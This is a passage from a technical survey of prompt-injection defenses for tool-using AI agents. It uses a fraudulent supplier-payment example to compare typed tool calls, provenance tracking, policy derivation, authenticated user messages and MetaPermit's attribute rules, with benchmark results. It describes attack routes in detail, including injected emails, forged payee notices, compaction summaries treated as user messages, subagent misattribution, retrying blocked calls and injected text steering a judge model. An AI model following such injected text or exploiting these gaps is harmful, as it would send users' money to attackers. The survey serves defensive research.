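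ELBA avoids having to guess how a shell will parse a command because it analyzes the program in the language it will run in. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault reported in March 2026, in which Claude Code checked only the first part of some compound commands against its deny rules.

The researchers evaluated ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The four models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks even without policies. To simulate the worst case, the researchers changed the software so that whenever a nested agent read an injection, it received the attacker's text as its task. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded. With policies, all 735 attacks failed on every model. The benchmark had scored 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks, but a manual review found no violations. The policies also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, the models completed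 40% to 48% of tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them.

This result depended on runtime checks as well as the type checker. The policies in the Slack test came from an existing Haskell library that tracks which sources a program has read and stops forbidden writes while the program is running. The types forced the model's code to go through the library.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3 to protect secrets. The Scala 3 compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses, such as access to a file or the network. Their system, TACIT, keeps secret data in a wrapper and lets only functions without capabilities process it. An agent's program can therefore compute the length of a secret document but can't send the document anywhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets reached the agent's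 output. Without the wrapper, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with one model and 8.4% with the other.

Agents performed about as well writing typed programs as making ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, the one model tested solved 41.7% of the problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it. On the customer-service tasks, at most 7.93% of programs needed another attempt before they compiled.

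Related designs differ in what the compiler checks. *LACUNA* (2026) treats each request to an agent as a gap of known type in the developer's program and checks the model's code before any of it runs. *ETAS* (2026) also checks the order of operations, so a developer can require approval before a particular action.

Odersky and colleagues argue that a separate policy language such as Cedar offers little more than access lists, because it can't require part of a computation to be free of side effects. The ability to require this helps protect secrets, but it makes little difference to the Norwood payment, where the danger lies in one well-formed call. They acknowledge that untrusted text can still influence the agent within the limits of its capabilities, and that TACIT doesn't ensure correct results. A program that pays the wrong supplier will compile if the agent has the capability to pay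 suppliers.

### The Norwood call with closed types

Suppose that the company has 500 suppliers on file and 40 unpaid invoices, and that it lets the agent pay at most 5,000 in any of three currencies. It could replace the original call with this one:

`pay(supplier_id, amount, currency, invoice_id, reason_code)`

| Argument | Type | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| supplier_id | one of 500 suppliers on file | 9.0 bits |
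| amount | a whole number of cents or pence, from 1 to 500,000 | 18.9 bits |
| currency | EUR, USD or GBP | 1.6 bits |
| invoice_id | one of 40 unpaid invoices | 5.3 bits |
| reason_code | `invoice_due`, `deposit`, `correction` or `refund` | 2.0 bits |

The whole call carries about 37 bits. A justification of 200 characters could carry about 1,300 on its own.

The supplier file still excludes the attacker's account, as it did when the call named only "Norwood". This protection comes from the source of the list, not from the type itself. If a closed type listed the account numbers in the inbox, the attacker's account would be one of the options.

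The call can be even shorter if the accounts already contain invoice 4471, with its supplier, amount and currency. The agent then needs to supply only `pay(invoice_id, reason_code)`. With 40 invoice IDs and 4 reason codes, there are 160 possible calls. If V is the set of calls that the types allow and L(v) is the loss if an attacker chooses call v, the worst possible loss from a single call is the maximum of L(v) over V. The company can find this maximum by checking all 160 calls, which it could never do for a free-text field. This check is needed because the number of bits measures only how many calls are possible, and even a short list is dangerous if it includes one very harmful call.

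A hijacked model can still choose a false reason code. Suppose the policy normally rejects a second payment for the same invoice but makes an exception for `correction`, because corrections reuse invoice numbers. An email that gets the agent to select `correction` could cause Norwood to be paid twice. The decision would depend on a claim from the agent, as it did when the justification was a sentence. The company can avoid this by never letting a code relax a rule, or by having the decision point check the accounts for evidence, such as a correction that a staff member has entered.

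The agent can also choose a wrong number of the correct type. If it pays invoice 4417 instead of 4471, the company does owe that money, but possibly to a different supplier. If the agent still supplies the amount, it can enter 120,000 cents or 12,000, and both have a valid type. The decision point can catch these errors only by comparing the values with the user's request or the company's records.

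### False values that fit the type

Jacob and colleagues exclude such errors from their threat model. They define prompt injection as any input that makes a model depart from its task, and they do not cover attempts to mislead the model with incorrect information. They acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined model to produce an irrelevant handoff, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection but which still makes the agent less useful.

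The distinction is hard to maintain for the quarantined model. If a review contains a hidden instruction to return a score of 0 and the model follows it, the model has departed from its task, so the attack meets the paper's definition of prompt injection. The method guarantees that the attacker's text can't reach the privileged model.

How much protection the exclusion gives up depends on what the attacker wants. In the calendar case it gives up little, because the attacker wants the descriptions of private events, and a false time slot won't reveal them. A hostile reviewer can lower a product's score with a hidden instruction, but a dishonest review could do much the same, and the median limits the effect of both.

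An attack on the bug-fixing agent could do more damage. A false report could direct it to a working security check and label the code "incorrect conditional logic". The privileged model might find no bug, or it might weaken the check. The experiment tested only whether the agent created an unrelated file, so it does not show how often this attack would succeed.

For payments, the exclusion covers almost the entire attack. If the schema allowed account numbers, a wrong one would pass through a handoff as easily as a correct one.

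Closed types are still valuable because they can limit an attacker to what anyone could do by submitting false information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and returns a boolean for whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering "true", but the attacker could have got the same answer by submitting an actual invoice. Companies already have defenses against false invoices, such as matching them to orders. To apply those defenses to an agent, the company has to know which values came from outside, but a boolean doesn't show which file it came from.

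## Tracking who wrote each value

Closed types can't protect the payee account, because the attacker's account number has the same type as Norwood's. The two differ only in where the agent got them. If the decision point has a record of each value's source (its provenance), it can require the payee account to come from the supplier file. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source, so permission to use the tool isn't enough.

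### Two models of integrity

In computer security, integrity means protection against improper changes, while confidentiality means protection against improper disclosure. Kenneth Biba developed an early theory of integrity for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba distinguished direct threats, which he compared to an assault with a knife, from indirect threats, which he compared to poison hidden in food. To stop indirect threats, a system must track where the information used in each access originally came from and the path it took. The fraudulent email is an indirect threat because the attacker can't reach the payment system but can supply data to an agent that can.

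Biba proposed several policies that give each program and each piece of data an integrity level. Under the strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level, so a trusted agent couldn't open the inbox at all. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent may open the email, but its own level then drops to the email's. If i(s) is the level of program s and i(o) is the level of the data o that it reads, the program's new level is

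min(i(s), i(o))

After that, the agent can't change anything at a higher level, such as the company's payment records. The ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level. According to Purdue University's slides on the models, this rests on the assumption that programs process their inputs correctly. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, so the low-water mark is the better starting point for agents.

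However, a business can't operate if levels can only fall, because its orders and invoices come from outside. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this in a 1987 model based on commercial accounting. Their model separates verified data, such as a ledger, from unverified data, such as keyboard input. Only certified procedures may change verified data. A procedure that takes unverified input must either transform it into verified data or reject it, whatever the input contains. For Norwood, a certified procedure might combine the phone check on a new bank account with a second employee's approval. If both steps succeed, the company enters the new account in the supplier file. Otherwise, it discards the request.

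### The Norwood call, argument by argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) applies the same ideas to tool calls. Each value v has a tag with three parts: the set of sources that contributed to it, O(v); its trust level, τ(v); and any checks that it still has to pass, B(v). When software combines two values, it merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

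When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and outstanding check from both and takes the lower of their trust levels. Only an explicit check can raise the trust level. The check issues a certificate for one specific use of the value, similar to the certified procedure that Clark and Wilson required.

The policy sets a minimum trust level and a list of forbidden sources for each argument. In the Norwood case, the tags would develop like this:

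1. The user's request arrives, and the software tags it as coming from the user.
2. The agent looks up invoice 4471 in the company's accounts. The tool returns the amount and currency, tagged as trusted.
3. The agent reads the email, which contains the attacker's account number. The software tags the whole email as untrusted.
4. The agent proposes the payment, and the decision point checks each argument.

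| Argument | Sources | Trust | Policy requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payee_account | the email | untrusted | trusted | fails |
| amount | company accounts | trusted | trusted | passes |
| currency | company accounts | trusted | trusted | passes |
| invoice_id | company accounts | trusted | trusted | passes |
| justification | the request and the email | untrusted | nothing | passes |

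One failed argument is enough to block the payment. The justification passes even though it is untrusted, because no rule relies on it.

### Getting labels past the model

The table assumes that the decision point can identify the email as the source of the account number, which is hard to do. Ordinary software can copy a source tag along with a value. But an agent's model reads the request, the accounts and the email as one sequence of text and then generates the call as new text, so the tags are lost. As *Kairos* (2026) notes, a monitor can't observe what happens inside the model, so it has to re-establish the tags when the call comes out.

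The simplest solution is to assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes. Costa and colleagues tested this with a basic agent that blocks consequential calls once the model has read untrusted data. GPT-4o's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. This rule would block the payment to Norwood even if the agent had copied the correct account from the supplier file, because it had also read the email.

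FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to Willison's dual-model pattern. It hides a value in a variable only if the value is less trusted than the conversation so far. If an email is hidden this way and the quarantined model extracts an account number from it, the number goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label. When the main model proposes a payment to the account in that variable, FIDES inserts the number and its label just before the policy check. The choice to pay is therefore trusted but the account is not, and a policy can block the payment by requiring both to be trusted. For sending a message, the policy might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body.

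The main model can also open a variable and read its contents, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later payments. This is why FIDES fails many tasks. It completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, partly because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

With policy checks, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without them. The labeling favored FIDES, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will appear. Their policies also did not check tool arguments, so the result is weak evidence about payments to an account number held in a variable.

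*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL as another version of the dual-model pattern. One model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value to track what it may be used for. An email can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false account number, which a policy then has to catch by checking the value's label. To use CaMeL, a company has to rebuild its agent around it.

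A monitor can instead leave the agent unchanged and compare each argument with values from trusted sources. *Kairos* keeps a set of the trusted values the agent has received so far. Once the agent had read the supplier file, the set would contain Norwood's account but not the attacker's. *AGATE* (2026) points out that checks based on content are difficult because agents rewrite values and the same content legitimately appears in several places. An account number with added spaces won't match unless the monitor normalizes it. An amount such as 1,200 may appear in both the accounts and the email, so a match shows only that the agent could have got it from a trusted source. This matters less for a payee account, because any matching account belongs to a real supplier, though possibly the wrong one.

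### Rules over an event graph

Some rules depend on the whole history of a call, including approvals and messages between agents. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. It draws an arrow from each event to any later event that the first may have influenced. Policies are in Datalog, a small logic language whose rules always produce an answer on a finite set of facts. A policy for Norwood could include these rules:

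`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').`

`Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).`

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and FORGE denies a tainted payment. The rules can follow a chain of any length, for example from an email to a summary to another agent's message to a payment. But FORGE treats everything a model writes as depending on all the messages it has read, so these rules would also block a payment to the correct account.

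Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that considers individual arguments. It asks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its destination has an acceptable source. They compared this policy with the FIDES rule on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Policy | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
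|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES rule | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Argument sources | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Looking at arguments nearly doubled task completion for about the same security. The test compared rules rather than complete systems, because its agent didn't have the hidden variables that FIDES uses to avoid tainting the conversation.

Like AWS's gateway, FORGE can use a language model to translate written requirements into rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee, so they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from the requirements. FORGE then enforces the rules exactly, including any remaining mistakes.

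### Policies derived from the user's request

A fixed policy has to cover every task, but a payment that is right for one request may be wrong for another. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, derive a policy from what the user has asked for. Progent works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. It has not yet seen any outside data.
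2. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result. If a change may be needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If a change from P to P′ gives A(P′) ⊆ A(P), it only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, so injected text can't give the agent a new permission without approval.

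On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with a simulated user who approved every expansion. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules that the model wrote before reading any outside data. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that users wouldn't have to approve many.

This method can fail on the Norwood request. The user never mentions an account number, so the first policy might allow the agent to pay any account. After reading the attacker's email, the policy model could propose a rule that allows payment only to the attacker's account. The solver would correctly find that the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one and apply it automatically. The attacker would then receive the money even though Progent's guarantee still held. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions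 required for the user's task.

They also assume that the request is benign, which is reasonable if the text really came from the user.

### When a summary takes the user's place

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the software running the agent has a model summarize the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex insert the summary as a message from the user. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. The code of eight other agent products does the same.

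Progent treats the text in the latest user message position as the user's request, so after compaction it can read the summary instead. In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

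Progent normally derives one policy per session, which a later summary couldn't replace. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request, because users often ask for several things in a session. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new one. The findings therefore apply to this modified Progent and to other systems that treat the latest user message as the user's words.

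To find out whether the summary's position mattered, they kept the rest of the session the same and changed what Progent read as the user's request:

| Text read as the request | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| A short message asking the agent to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
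| The short message, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The last two rows used the same kind of summary, and all 28 summaries supplied as tool results contained the attacker's account. The policy changed only when the summary appeared as the user's message.

The summary's wording also affected whether the policy named the attacker's account. Among summaries that kept the account, policies named it in 7 of 230 cases when the summary used a warning word such as "suspicious" or "injection", and in 349 of 536 when it didn't. In a controlled test, adding one warning sentence reduced the share of policies that named the account from 61% to 39%. When the summary left the account out, the policy still allowed the attacker's transfer in 78 of 410 cases, because it set no limit on who could receive the money.

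When the attacker's account number came from an injected instruction, the stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, marked it as suspect in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely marked an account number that an attacker had presented as ordinary information.

The most worrying test involved a payee that the user had already specified. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which the attacker had written, stated a different account as plain data, with no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and two other settings varied which model wrote the policy:

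| Policy model | From the summary | From the user's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of policies that allowed payment to the notice's account. Each summary figure is based on 320 policies. The user's messages contained enough to choose the right account, but the summary put the two accounts side by side. When the researchers ran an agent under the policies from the summaries, it completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

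### A limit on judging text alone

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries or policy models can't fully solve this problem. Let t be all the text that an authorization system reads, including one record with an account number. The system doesn't know who wrote which part of t. The text has one probability distribution, P_L, when a legitimate source wrote the record, and another, P_A, when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the system allows a payment to the account in each case. Then

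p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The theorem means that a system can accept genuine records more often than forged ones only to the extent that their texts differ.

To prove this, let g(t) be the probability that the system allows the payment after reading t. Because the text is the system's only input, g(t) is the same whoever wrote the record. Then p_L is the average of g(t) over genuine texts, and p_A is its average over forged ones. The difference p_L − p_A is greatest when g(t) is 1 for every text that is more likely to be genuine than forged, and 0 for all others. That maximum equals the total variation distance, so no system can exceed it, and an ideal one could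 reach it.

Suppose 80% of genuine notices and 50% of forged ones include the tenant's reference number, and the two kinds are otherwise indistinguishable. The total variation distance between the two is 0.3. A system that accepts only notices with a reference number would accept 80% of the genuine notices and 50% of the forgeries. To accept 95% of the genuine notices, it would also have to accept three-quarters of the notices without a number, and would then accept 87.5% of the forgeries.

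In a perfect forgery, the attacker uses the landlord's format and draws values from the same distribution, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the notice. Then P_L = P_A, the distance is 0, and p_L = p_A. A system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must also accept 95% of forged ones, and to refuse every forgery it must refuse every genuine notice. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes forged notices from genuine ones.

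This is an extreme case. If landlords rarely change banks, a notice with a new account is itself some evidence of fraud. But the theorem explains why the models did well with hidden instructions and badly with plain data. Genuine notices from landlords contain account numbers but no orders to an AI agent.

The labels that separate user messages from tool results identify where text came from. Compaction removes them by putting everything into one user message. Even with the labels, the system couldn't tell a genuine notice from a forged one, because both arrive through the same tool, so it would need to authenticate the notice's source.

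### Carrying the user's words across

The fix that Fei and colleagues propose is to give the agent and the authorization system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy model reads only the user's own messages, word for word. A message authentication code, a short tag that can be produced only with a secret key, protects each message:

1. When a user message arrives, the software assigns it a number and computes a tag from the message, its number and the session.
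2. At compaction, trusted software copies all the tagged messages unchanged and computes another tag over the complete list.
3. Before the model derives a new policy, a gate checks every tag, the order of the messages, and whether any are missing.
4. If all the checks succeed, the policy model receives the messages. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy, which permits no calls.

The deployer can also have the software tag results from trusted tools. The tags on messages prevent an attacker from inserting a forged one. The check on order prevents an attacker from replaying an old message, such as last month's request to pay a bill. The check for missing messages prevents an attacker from removing a cancellation and leaving the original request in place.

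Fei and colleagues then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Authenticated messages | summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated messages | summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
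| Authenticated messages | only the user's messages | 1 | 26 |
| Request, without compaction | full conversation | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place, no attacker action succeeded when the agent read the summary. One succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but the same attack had also succeeded without compaction. With only 40 episodes, an attack that works 7% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never succeeding.

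Moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well as the gate in these episodes. The main evidence for the gate is the rent example, where the user's latest message asked the agent to pay the rent but didn't include an account. A policy based on that message alone didn't restrict who could be paid. The gate kept the user's earlier message, which contained the landlord's account, and blocked all 34 attempts to pay the attacker.

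The guarantee holds only if the software correctly identifies which messages come from the user, the agent can't read the keys or change the counters, and attackers have no influence over any source that the software tags as trusted. If the user pastes an email into the conversation, its text counts as the user's own. The gate can't supply a value that the user never gave. "Pay Norwood's October invoice" will reach the policy model unchanged, but the account still has to come from somewhere else, such as the supplier file.

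CaMeL depends less on the position of the request because it attaches permissions to values. It still completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking episodes after compaction, compared with none when the researchers removed the injected text from the summary. OpenAI has changed Guardian, the component of Codex that reviews actions, to attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary to claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new version approved none.

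### Delegation to subagents

Many agents divide a large task among subagents, each with its own conversation. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes the subagent's instructions, and the software delivers them as a user message. Fei and colleagues saw this in all 78 subagent transcripts they collected. An authorization system that reads the latest user message will therefore attribute the parent's words to the user.

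In the Norwood case, a parent agent might read the attacker's email and tell a payment subagent to send 1,200 euros to the account listed there. The subagent has never seen the email. A policy derived from its instructions would name the attacker's account, because the payment request appears to come from a user. The same error can occur in the other direction if the software delivers the subagent's report to the parent as a user message.

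Fei and colleagues argue that their gate would also work here, because it authenticates the user's words when they first arrive, but they haven't tested it with several agents. The subagent's policy model would receive the original request, "Pay Norwood's October invoice", along with the parent's instruction, labeled as coming from an agent. A safe rule would let that instruction narrow what the user's request allows but never add to it. The payee account would still have to come from the supplier file.

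Progent can treat a group of agents as a single system with one policy. Shi and colleagues tested this on a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A shared policy is suitable when all the agents work for the same user, but agents that serve different people need separate policies.

Approvals also need a clear scope. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which several agents look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before using the data, and the policy tied that approval to one agent in one session, so an agent could not rely on an approval that its predecessor had received. The agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. The system gave the correct answer in every trial.

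### Correct source, false value

Provenance shows who supplied a value, but not whether the value is true. Suppose the user believes the fraudulent email and types the attacker's account number into the request. The gate will preserve the number exactly, and the record will correctly show that it came from the user. The record would also be accurate and the payment wrong if a clerk had already copied the attacker's account number into the supplier file.

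The definition of integrity in Biba's 1977 report has the same limit. A system has integrity if it can be trusted to follow a defined code of behavior, whether or not that code is good. So a company that trusts its supplier file still has to verify each change to it.

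## Models that fill in attributes and fixed rules that decide

A record of sources can show that an account number came from an email, but not whether the user wanted the payment. Finding that out requires comparing the user's request with the proposed call. Fixed rules can't interpret a sentence, and a model that reads everything and answers "allow" or "block" gives an attacker a single answer to corrupt. In several systems from 2026, a language model reads the text but may only choose values from fixed lists, and ordinary software applies an ordered set of rules to those values.

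### MetaPermit's attributes and rules

The clearest example is *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). Whenever the agent proposes a call, a model fills in five attributes:

| Attribute | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | true, false |
| `intent_clarity` | Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
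| `intent_risk` | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the user's request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations. The software goes through nine rules in order and applies the first that matches:

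1. Block if the user didn't ask for an action.
2. Block if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Block if the tool is misaligned.
4. Block if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Block if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Block if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Block everything else.

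Only 8 of the 96 combinations lead to "allow". The first eight rules cover all 96, so the ninth is a safeguard against invalid values. If the software can't read the model's answer, it fills in values that the rules block.

An auditor can check all 96 combinations in advance and can later see which value and rule blocked a call. But *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The rules guarantee the same result only when the five values are the same, and those values may be wrong.

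When MetaPermit blocks a call, it returns an explanation so the agent can try a better one. In a test on 70 attack cases, agents completed 60.0% of tasks with these explanations, 52.9% with a generic refusal and 50.0% with no message.

### The Norwood call under MetaPermit

The payment to the attacker's account would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes `pay` with the account from the email and the justification "bank details updated, approved by finance".
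2. The software sends the model the user's request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of all earlier tool calls. The model therefore reads both the attacker's email and the justification.
3. The model should find that the user wants an action (true), that the request is clear, that the risk is high and that the tool is direct.
4. The model chooses a value for `intent_input_alignment`. If it chooses "misaligned", rule 4 blocks the payment. If it chooses "aligned", rule 8 allows it.

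The model's instructions make the last choice difficult. The model must choose "misaligned" if a value appears only in outside content and the request doesn't need it, but a payment needs an account, so this rule doesn't apply. If the user didn't specify a value, the model can accept any value that seems reasonable given the request. An email about Norwood's new bank details could make the attacker's account seem reasonable, and the justification would support it.

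Ma and colleagues describe an easier banking case, in which the user wants to repay a friend and the injected text contains an instruction to transfer money to an unrelated account. The model sets the attributes to true, clear, high, direct and misaligned. As in the Norwood case, only one attribute prevents the payment.

### Results on simulated attacks

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with 60 open-ended tasks. In AgentDyn, outside content sometimes contains instructions that the agent needs to follow, so a defense can't reject them all. The researchers combined user tasks and attacks into 1,509 pairs and tested each pair with five standard attack wordings, which gave 7,545 cases. The same model acted as the agent and filled in the attributes.

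They also ran CaMeL, which tracks where values come from, and IPIGuard. In IPIGuard, a model plans a graph of tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the agent has to stay within that graph. Task completion here means completion under attack:

| Model | Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 26.49% | 62.37% |
| Qwen3-235B | CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% |
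| Qwen3-235B | IPIGuard | 3.14% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | MetaPermit | 0.00% | 50.13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.83% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.27% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.92% |

With both models, MetaPermit had the lowest attack success and the highest completion of the three defenses. The 0.08% represents six cases. In all six, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, where the model rejected it, so no malicious call ran.

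The results behind these averages differ greatly between the benchmarks. With Qwen3-235B, the agent completed 71.2% of AgentDojo cases under MetaPermit and 64.7% without a defense, probably because attacks distracted the undefended agent from its task. On AgentDyn, it completed only 14.5% under MetaPermit, compared with 58.5% without a defense. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit reduced completion on AgentDyn from 47.2% to 27.6%. Ma and colleagues derived the five attributes from AgentDojo's tasks, which may explain part of the gap between the benchmarks.

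MetaPermit's comparison with CaMeL and IPIGuard depends heavily on the models. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. With MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL had 5,581 runs in which both the task and the attack failed. Of these, 4,706 ended after at most two tool calls, often because the model had written a program that fetched data but didn't finish the task. With IPIGuard, the model often wrote its planned calls as ordinary text, which the software couldn't run. The paper's headline improvement of up to 109% in task completion is MetaPermit's gain over CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7, so it partly reflects that model's trouble with CaMeL's format.

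MetaPermit also depends on its model. With the same rules but the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.50% of all attacks and 5.83% of attacks on banking tasks succeeded.

To find out whether the fixed lists help, the researchers had the same models return "allow" or "block" directly on a sample of cases:

| Model | Method | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Attributes and rules | 0.20% | 45.66% |
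| MiniMax-M2.7 | Direct verdict | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | Attributes and rules | 0.00% | 29.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct verdict | 0.25% | 12.75% |

The larger benefit was in completed tasks, especially with Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues state that the output format was the only difference, but the prompts in their appendix also differ in their instructions. MetaPermit's prompt includes a definition of every value, a warning that tool results may contain injections, and guidance on how to treat arguments from outside content. The direct-verdict prompt is a few lines long and includes none of these. Better instructions could account for some or all of the improvement.

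### How often the verdict changes

Ma and colleagues also report that MetaPermit's decisions are 31% more consistent than direct verdicts. They ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct method. That is a 31% relative increase but a difference of only 5 queries, and MetaPermit's verdicts varied for the other 58%. On average, 90% of MetaPermit's runs agreed with the most common verdict for the query, compared with 87% for the direct method.

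The rules remove some of the variation. All five values stayed the same for only 3 of the 50 queries, but for 18 of the other 47, the different combinations always led to the same verdict. The researchers left the model's sampling settings at the provider's defaults, so less random settings might reduce the variation further.

Inconsistent verdicts are a security problem because an agent can retry a blocked call. If the model wrongly approves a certain call 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. MetaPermit reuses its earlier values when a query is identical, but each refusal adds a message to the tool results, so a repeated call probably counts as a new query. The software could prevent this by recording which calls it has blocked.

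### What the model reads

Ma and colleagues say that retrieved content cannot influence `intent_is_action` and `intent_clarity` because these depend only on the user's request. In the appendix, however, the model chooses all five values in one answer, from a prompt that includes the earlier tool results. The model is instructed to treat those results as untrusted, but no software prevents them from influencing the two attributes.

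In a stress test, the researchers gave the model 95 malicious calls without waiting for an agent to propose them. They also injected text that disclosed the attributes and the rule for allowing a call, and that told the model which values to choose. The rules blocked all 95 calls. The injected text never changed either alignment value from blocking to allowing, but it lowered the risk value from high to low in 16.8% of calls.

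The two attributes that retrieved content supposedly can't influence also changed. `intent_is_action` switched to an allowing value in two calls (2.1%), and `intent_clarity` did so in one (1.1%). These changes could be random, since the model's values often vary between runs, but the design doesn't rule out the injected text as the cause.

A designer could close this gap by inferring the two attributes in a separate model call that receives only the user's request. The software would need to make this call only once per request. The call wouldn't help with the Norwood payment, though, because the user did ask for an action and the request was clear, so both attributes already had allowing values and an attacker didn't need to change them.

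The stress test also included few attacks like the one on Norwood. The tool attribute alone would have blocked 94 of the 95 calls, presumably because the attacker wanted something unrelated to the user's task. So at most one call depended on the model detecting that a suitable tool had the wrong arguments.

The model's answer also lists items in the call that don't match the request, and this field has no fixed set of values. The list doesn't affect the verdict, but MetaPermit can include the items in its explanation to the agent. Some free text can therefore return to the agent's input, although the agent has usually read the same text already.

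### Rules that a model drafts

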